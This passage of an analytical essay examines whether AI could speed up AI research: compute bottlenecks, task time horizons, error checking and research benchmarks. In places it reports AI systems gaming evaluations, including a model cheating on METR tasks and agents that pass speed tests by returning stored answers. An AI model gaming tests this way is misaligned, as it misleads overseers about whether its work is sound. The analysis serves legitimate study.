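Researchers could easily estimate an elasticity of 0.71 when the true value is 0.83, yet the ceilings these values imply differ almost sixfold. With a hundred times today's labour, the difference between the two elasticities matters much less.

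The ceiling also depends on the weights. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that leading AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and the rest on people. If α is two thirds rather than a half, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which full automation could lead to runaway growth on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, AI labour can substitute for additional chips, and growth explodes when r, the return to research in Eth and Davidson's model, exceeds one. If σ is below one, growth explodes only if ideas get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI,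 which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is exactly one, there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, but adding labour alone still helps less than adding both. For the feedback loop to feed on itself, labour's share of research multiplied by r must then exceed one. If that share is one third, r must be above three. Ho and Whitfill find that this adjustment puts all their estimates of r for AI software below the threshold, including those that had been above it.

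Like an r below one, a ceiling rules out lasting acceleration but still allows a large temporary gain. For the wider economy, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting rise in its growth rate.

### What the companies' own spending shows

Most published estimates of σ come from manufacturing and other established industries. Whitfill and Wu try to measure it for AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

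If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises. It can be estimated from how companies respond to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will barely change its mix.

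The data are thin, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where those exist and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

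They then fit two versions of the CES formula. The first counts total research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

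The answers differ because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing halves while the leading models need ten times as much of it. An experiment at 1% of the leading model's size then costs five times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If we count what they bought as computing, they bought much more of it as its price fell, which is what they would do if it could replace researchers. But if we count it as large experiments, they kept paying for them even as the price rose, which is what they would do if researchers couldn't do without them.

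Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either answer. The total-compute version has the better data. But if it were correct, the estimate shouldn't have changed when they accounted for the size of the leading models, and it changed completely.

The low estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and compute per researcher closely tracks training compute whatever happens to prices. Prices therefore appear to have little effect, which pushes the estimated elasticity, σ, towards zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time. Even if the assumption holds, the margin of error extends to an elasticity of about 0.7, where the ceiling with equal weights would be around five.

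### The dispute over experiments

Before these estimates existed, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that experiment compute would hold back the feedback loop. Epoch's earlier work had put a software-only explosion at about even odds if research labour were the only input, but Erdil and Barnett think labour is probably not the only input. Of the areas of software Epoch has compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at three to four times a year. Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that experiments matter, though not as proof that labour can't replace them.

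Erdil and Barnett estimate the strength of the bottleneck using a study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. They write that at this value, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Epoch adds that researchers had already automated much of their programming, first with software libraries and then with language models, without any explosion in scientific progress. That point is weaker now, since METR estimated in October 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But a doubling is well below the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, so Epoch's argument still holds.

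Experiments have diminishing returns of their own. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test each proposed change and publish the results. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures research effort by the number of these tests and estimates r at 0.83, with a margin of error that includes one. On that estimate, doubling the total number of tests makes the program about 1.8 times as efficient. If the same holds for AI, a company's growth will slow if it can't increase its number of experiments.

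Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, answered Epoch in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that studies of manufacturing tell us much about AI research, because the ratio of labour to capital in them varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but an AI company would get smarter and faster ones as well. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

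These objections make the figure of 0.7 less trustworthy, but they don't give us a better one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the true elasticity could be below the manufacturing figure as well as above it.

Davidson argues for a higher value of ρ because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. They could also make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He therefore finds it implausible that unlimited labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. This leads him to put ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this estimate on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit on the speed-up.

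Davidson also argues that compute is the wrong thing to hold fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of AI researchers. This argument assumes that experiments on older models are good enough. If experiments have to keep up with the latest models, they become more demanding when a company uses its better algorithms to train a more capable model. In Whitfill and Wu's large-experiment version, the two effects cancel exactly, so better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments the company can run.

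Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. He argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This history isn't decisive, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and may have made up for some of the lost experiments. The leading companies may also have kept their own experiments going by buying a larger share of the chips.

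In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports evidence for Epoch's side. His team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If future breakthroughs are like this, a company could run thousands of low-compute experiments and still miss the ideas that matter most.

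Even so, some routes to better AI may not depend on large experiments. Davidson points out that researchers might make progress by using existing models better or by having models generate their own training data, and one successful route would be enough. He also cites longer-run studies that find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever has become cheap. He thinks fast AI systems might reorganise research within weeks.

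Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software-only explosion despite compute bottlenecks. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He expects bottlenecks to matter mainly in the later stages of the explosion. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found no clear bottleneck for the next year.

Most of the disagreement is about whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in bigger ones. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Only a few companies could run the most informative version, because testing an idea at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one.

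### Why value moves to whatever is still slow

Economists have studied the same problem for the economy as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks in which every task is essential. The tasks a firm does worst, its "weak links", limit its total output however much it produces at the others. The paper sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, well below the value in Epoch's argument.

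Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is one and the formula is Amdahl's limit with shares of cost instead of time. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so at σ = 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2%. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of output, total output would rise by about 18% at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 0.5.

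These small gains come with a shift in spending. As a task gets cheaper, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on tasks that are still slow. For example, computers' share of US business income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. For the same reason, cheap code should make chips and good judgement more valuable in an AI company.

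The weak links may be temporary. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up for at least the next 50 years in every case they consider. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if people must always do 3% of the tasks, it eventually falls to the rate at which people improve. When the model follows the past record of American business as a whole, these two outcomes look the same for 75 years, so early growth would be little help in predicting which will happen. When machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes shortly before 2060. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks quickly enough.

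AI research might lose its weak links sooner than the wider economy, because it doesn't require tasks like wiring houses or teaching kindergarten. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's work to predict only a modest effect on economic growth, while accepting that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. AI companies can therefore have a strong feedback loop even while weak links limit the economy, at least while investors keep paying for the chips.

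### Judgement, data and training runs

If compute isn't the limit, something else will be, and Jones (2026) suggests human judgement in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Each of us has access to about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. One reason, he writes, is that people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Judgement takes two days of the ten-day cycle, so making every other step instant would speed up the cycle only fivefold.

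Judgement also affects how much compute a team needs. If one idea in ten works, each success takes ten experiments on average. A model that chose better ideas, so that one in five worked, would halve the compute needed per success, while a model that proposed many poor ideas would make the shortage of chips worse. Lambert and Anthropic's disagreement over whether models can learn research judgement is therefore partly about compute. Checking could also become a bottleneck, because the more work AI produces, the more there is to check.

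Data may limit progress in a different way. Some of the gains that seem to come from better algorithms may come from better training data, and Ho and Whitfill would be less inclined to expect a software intelligence explosion if most of the gains came from data. Technologik points out that companies learn their models' strengths and weaknesses partly from real-world use, which also produces data for the next generation of models. Hiring more AI researchers doesn't speed up this feedback, because customers don't finish their projects any sooner.

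*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about data in the long run. In its model, data from one task can help automate others. If tasks are connected enough, this eventually leads to full automation, even when they are strong complements. In the short run, though, a few closely related tasks, perhaps coding and mathematics, may automate quickly while little of the benefit reaches the rest of the economy.

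Training runs take time and money, and both limit progress. Ord's generation time includes the wait for results, and Ho and Whitfill note that extra researchers can't eliminate this wait, partly because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. More chips can shorten some of the waiting, but a company has to pay for them before it knows how much its next models will earn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is quoted in Technologik as saying that the company would go bankrupt if he bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year for 2027 and revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

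## How unreliable work weakens the loop

The arithmetic so far assumes that AI's work is correct. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in minutes but makes a mistake, a researcher has to find and fix it, which may take longer than writing the code would have. If nobody finds the mistake, the experiment may give a false result that misleads researchers in later experiments. One argument for a weak feedback loop is therefore that AI speeds up research only where its work is reliable enough for researchers to use. Models could keep improving on tests while researchers spent most of the time they saved checking and fixing the models' work.

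### Errors over a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps, yet a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

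The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of each other and cannot be undone. Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks by giving them the plan and knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Models made more mistakes once the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. But agents can also recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, found that newer agents were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

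### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how these effects add up. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a skilled person would need. Success then declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life. For a task of length t,

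chance of success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This model also implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model badly. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The half-life model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. Earlier AI models also had shorter 80% horizons than predicted, but by a smaller factor. METR's original study found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times.

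Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to study how long things last:

chance of success = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

Here λ (lambda) sets the length of task an agent can manage, and κ (kappa) sets how the failure rate changes during the task. If κ is one, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is below one, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. He suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later.

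Ord accepted this evidence in February 2026 and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. But the Weibull curve doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5 either. The predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes with κ at 0.6 and 82 minutes with κ at 0.9. Matching the measured 27 minutes would take a κ of about 0.48. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord writes that he had expected an unusually low κ for Opus 4.5 because its 50% and 80% horizons were so far apart. But Hamilton's new fit gave it a κ similar to that of other agents. Ord was puzzled by this and inclined to suspect noise in the data.

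### What the Opus 4.5 result can show

The horizon estimates are very noisy. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledged that the model's true 50% horizon might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The lower end of the margin of error was 1 hour and 49 minutes. Even a 50% horizon that short would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes under the half-life model, so an error in the 50% horizon alone probably doesn't explain the result.

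The 27-minute estimate could also be wrong. METR gets both horizons from one curve fitted to all the tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of those tasks take people between one and four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that those taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. The 27-minute estimate falls within this range, where a small error in the success rate can move the 80% horizon by many minutes because difficulty barely changes with length. Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. The Opus 4.5 result is therefore evidence against a strict half-life, but it doesn't show which curve is right.

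More precise horizons wouldn't show whether the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten. The agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed at under 4% of ten-hour tasks. Instead it succeeds at 25%, almost all of them easy. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

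In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a horizon curve of this kind can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. He instead compares repeated runs of the same task, which show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In METR's older dataset, this suggests that all five leading models become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, and difficulty for AI may simply grow faster than the time people need.

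The cause of failures affects what a company can do about them. Dividing a long research project into short pieces and checking each one should help a great deal if mistakes accumulate, but if some tasks are beyond the model, doing this only reveals the failure sooner.

The shape of the curve matters even more for work that nobody checks. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 implies 15 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20.

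### When delegation saves time

A model doesn't have to succeed 99% of the time to be useful, as long as someone can check its work. Suppose a person needs h hours for a task and v hours to check an agent's attempt, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failure by hand, the average time is v + (1 − p)h, so

speedup = h / (v + (1 − p)h)

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, use the same formula but add the time the model takes. Leaving that out assumes that the person does something else while the agent works. For a task that takes a person eight hours, the results are:

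| Time to check | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 6 minutes | 2.0 | 4.7 | 16 | 80 |

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if p, the agent's chance of success, is greater than v/h, where v is the time a person needs to check the work and h is the time they would need to do it themselves. On an eight-hour task with a one-hour check, an agent that succeeds one time in five saves a little time. If the check takes four hours, an agent that succeeds half the time saves none. Even a perfect agent can't make the work more than h/v times as fast if someone has to check everything. This is Amdahl's law, with checking as the step that doesn't get faster.

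The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. People don't need to redo a failed task from scratch when the attempt is mostly right. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5's losing attempts, the experts most often called the work acceptable but worse than a professional's. People can also learn which tasks to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of one kind of task and 5% of another, and both take four hours to check. Delegating everything saves no time, but delegating only the first kind gives a speedup of 1.3.

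These replies weaken the claim that AI must be highly reliable before it can help. A modest speedup requires only a success rate somewhat above v/h, while a large one requires both a high success rate and a quick check. Raising the success rate from 50% to 95% increases the speedup much less when checking takes half a day than when it takes six minutes.

### Errors that nobody catches

The formula also assumes that checking finds every failure. Suppose that in the one-hour case, with p at 0.95, one task in 100 contains an error that checking misses and that later adds 80 hours of work. This adds 0.8 hours to the average task, and the speedup falls from 5.7 to 3.6. If each such error added 660 hours, it would cancel the gain.

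Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the "break-even defect cost": the time saved per task divided by the increase in undetected errors. The formula uses the increase because people also make undetected errors. A flawed result in a minor experiment may waste little time, while one that leads a company to use the wrong method in a large training run could easily waste more than 660 hours of work.

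Better AI models may not reduce the number of undetected errors. In Lijo's model, a person keeps checking a draft until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. As long as the AI's error rate is above that level, the person leaves an undetected error in about 0.85% of drafts, however high the rate is. An AI that makes a tenth as many mistakes saves about 11 minutes of checking per draft, but the finished work is no more accurate. This result depends on a simple assumption about how people search for errors, and Lijo finds that it holds only approximately under some other assumptions.

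In AI research, undetected errors can spread. Suppose an agent tests a new set of training data without noticing that it contains the answers to some test questions. The model scores higher, so the team adopts the data and compares every later idea with the inflated score. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and a decision rests on 20 of them, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. The next model may learn from the flawed data, and if that makes it a worse researcher, it will introduce more errors of its own.

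How often this happens is unclear. Later work should expose many errors, because a company will usually notice that a change makes models worse when it tries the change at a larger scale. Errors that make a model look better than it is are more likely to survive, since researchers have less reason to investigate a good score. These errors could make progress appear faster while slowing it.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modeled production as a series of steps whose qualities multiply, so one bad step can ruin a product however good the others are. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a research result is sound only if its idea, code, experiment, interpretation and decision are all sound. If people get four of these steps right 99% of the time and AI gets the fifth right 90% of the time, the result is sound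 86% of the time. If AI does all five steps at 90%, the figure drops to 59%.

Because quality multiplies across steps, improvements also matter more when AI does more of the steps. Raising AI's quality from 90% to 95% produces about 6% more sound results when AI does one step, but 31% more when it does all five. If AI research works like this, unreliable AI would hold back full automation more than assistance, and each gain in reliability would matter more as AI took over more of the cycle.

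But in much of research, a mistake does less damage than in a shuttle launch. If only one idea in ten works anyway, a team with plenty of other ideas loses little by wrongly rejecting a good one. Kremer's model fits a large training run better, because the run combines many changes and the company can't afford to repeat it.

### Retries and automatic checks

When a computer can reliably check the answer, an unreliable agent can work almost as well as a reliable one, because it can try again after each failure. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, four attempts give a 94% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.5⁴), and people spend no time on the failures.

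Retries help less when people have to check the work. By the delegation formula, another attempt saves time only if its chance of success, p, is greater than v/h, the time to check an attempt divided by the time to do the task by hand. The same condition applies to the first attempt. In Patwardhan and colleagues' data, reviewing an attempt took experts 27% as long as doing the task. GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time, so repeated attempts raised its estimated speedup from 1.12 to 1.39. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so repeated attempts lowered its estimated speedup from 0.87 to 0.46.

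Checking a result in AI research may require running an experiment. Testing a program's speed takes seconds, but the only convincing test of a training method may be to train a model with it. Testing four attempts then uses four times as much compute as testing one, and compute for experiments may already be the scarcest input to AI research.

The 94% figure also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. On METR's tasks, attempts are strongly correlated. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when a model attempts the same task several times, all the attempts have the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent.

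Suppose a model always solves 40% of tasks, never solves another 40%, and has an even chance on the rest. It succeeds half the time on a single attempt, and four attempts all succeed or all fail on 82.5% of tasks, which is close to what Nguyen and Fithian found. At least one of the four attempts succeeds on only 59% of tasks, compared with 94% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance. It may work better to give the agent new information between attempts, such as an error message, or to switch to a different model than to repeat the same request.

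Retries can also select for cheating. An agent whose task is to make a program faster might write code that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of solving the task properly and a 2% chance of fooling the test. If the agent tries until it passes, one in six accepted results is false. On a harder task, where the chance of a proper solution is 1%, two thirds are false. On a task the agent can't solve at all, it has an 87% chance of fooling the test at least once in 100 attempts. A pass on a weak test is therefore less trustworthy after more attempts, especially on the hardest problems, where a breakthrough would be most valuable.

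### AI that checks AI

Companies could use AI instead of people for much of the checking. Chen and colleagues rank the available checks by strength, from formal proofs down to a model's opinion of its own work. The stronger the check, the more a system has managed to improve itself. They cite an influential finding that without outside feedback, language models largely can't correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They also report that models that reward themselves learn to exploit weaknesses in their own judgement.

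Lijo tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of another model's work. It received short business briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up the original numbers. Lijo had put a wrong figure into 30% of the briefs. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. Telling the reviewer to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified but still made no lookups.

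The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked at a line that revealed it. It failed when it checked too little, which a company could fix by requiring a full check. But Lijo's errors were wrong numbers with known correct values, and a reviewer might miss a flawed experimental design even after reading every line.

A second reviewer helps most if it misses different errors from the first. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. Two copies of the same model may miss nearly the same errors, especially if the model that wrote the work tends to miss them too.

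A company also needs evidence before it can stop checking. Lijo calculates that it would need to audit about 350 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. A new model or a new kind of task would require new audits, so frequent releases increase the amount of checking.

### What reliability does to the growth condition

In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the feedback loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 15% more productive. Reliability isn't a separate term in the calculation, but it affects how much useful work a more capable model adds. The delegation formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, though the estimate that follows is inferred from the formula and is not a published result.

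In METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. On METR's curve, this means that each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on a given task, for example from 1:1 to 2:1. For an eight-hour task, the gains from longer horizons are then:

| 50% horizon | Chance of success | Speedup with a one-hour check | Gain from the last doubling | Same gain with a six-minute check |
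|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 1.6 | 27% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 67% | 2.2 | 36% | 48% |
| 32 hours | 80% | 3.1 | 41% | 63% |
| 64 hours | 89% | 4.2 | 38% | 72% |
| 128 hours | 94% | 5.4 | 28% | 73% |
| 256 hours | 97% | 6.4 | 18% | 67% |

With a one-hour check, each doubling saves more time than the last until the agent succeeds about 80% of the time. After that, checking takes up most of the remaining time, so further gains in reliability save less and less. Past improvements are a poor guide to the next one. A company whose agents succeed half the time may soon see much larger gains, while one whose agents succeed 95% of the time may need faster checks more than better agents.

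These gains are large, but probably not enough on their own. If the horizon doubled three times a year while models gained 15 points on the index, each doubling would cover five points and have to make research about twice as productive, but the best case in the table is a 73% gain. If the wider gap between Opus 4.5's horizons is typical, each doubling raises the odds of success by only half, and the gains are smaller. Undetected errors would reduce them further.

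The table covers only one kind of task. A longer horizon also lets researchers delegate tasks they previously had to do themselves, and if the qualities of the steps multiply, a gain at every step could be worth more than the table shows. The table also assumes that the cost of checking stays fixed. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect growing pressure to automate any tasks that still need people. Checking would be an obvious target, but automating it strengthens the loop only if the automatic checker is reliable.

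## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Researchers have tested AI systems on work from most parts of the research cycle. A computer can score some of these tasks, for example by measuring how fast a program runs, but experts have to judge the results of others. AI systems already beat skilled people at making a program faster, but they do much worse when nobody tells them what to measure.

High scores show that AI can help with research, but not that the help compounds. Testing for compounding would require comparing how well each version of a system improves the next, and very few tests do this.

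### Time horizons

Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic notes that this is near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, cheated on some of the tasks, and its estimated 50% horizon depends heavily on how those attempts are counted. METR normally counts them as failures, which gives about 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. When METR (2026) left them out, it had no data for several of the long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

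The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. Anthropic puts the recent pace at one doubling every four months, so the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by about as much as a year and a half of progress.

For a company deciding what to delegate, 11.3 hours is probably the most useful figure, because a cheated result isn't usable work. But it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it hadn't found a shortcut.

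If Sol's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, the half-life model implies an 80% horizon of about 3.6 hours. METR measured a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon. The same ratio would put Sol's 80% horizon at about one hour. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that even a model with a 50% horizon longer than a working day may be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

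METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because the conclusion relies partly on that trend, it isn't independent evidence about whether the trend has changed.

### Optimising against a fixed score

AI has made its most dramatic gains on tasks with a single number to improve. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model the same program, which trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Clark lists the average speedups:

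| Model | Date | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. If the original program took an hour, Opus 4's version would take about 21 minutes and Mythos Preview's a little over one minute.

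The speedup doubled about every two and a half months until November, every three and a half months until February, and every two and a half months again until April. The four averages fit steady exponential improvement and a modest acceleration equally well.

Neither Anthropic's essay nor Clark's newsletter includes the program, so outsiders can't tell how much obvious waste it contained at the start or how close Mythos Preview has come to the limit of the hardware. Because the human comparison covers only a fourfold speedup, it doesn't show what a skilled person could achieve in a week or a month.

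According to The Decoder, OpenAI's RSI index combines several kinds of task, including debugging research systems, making low-level chip code and training methods more efficient, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an introduction to self-improving AI, gives scores of 41.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the scores can't be read as the share of research tasks each model can complete.

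The missing details matter because the slowest step can limit the whole research cycle. A gain of 16.2 points could come from moderate progress on every task, which would help throughout the cycle. It could also come from a large gain in chip code and almost none in running experiments, which would help much less. OpenAI doesn't treat the score as a sign that full automation is close. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

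OpenAI has also tried Sol on a real job, the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. OpenAI claimed that Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this claim doesn't appear in the 81-page system card. Even if the claim is accurate, Sol helped produce a model weaker than itself, whereas a feedback loop needs each model to help produce a stronger one.

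Independent tests of post-training have been less favourable. In PostTrainBench, agents adapt small open models to do well on a chosen benchmark. Clark reports that models trained by the best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions post-trained by AI companies' own researchers.

### Systems that rewrite AI agents

Agents can also modify each other. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the program that writes the model's prompts, manages its memory and determines what it tries next. Since the harness is ordinary code, an AI system can rewrite it, test the new version and keep it if it scores higher.

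In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system they built at the company Weco AI. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, for example one that trains a model to make predictions. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if the new research agent's solutions score higher on data it never saw.

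AIDE² ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites of the research agent and kept seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites, so seven is the highest number from three runs.

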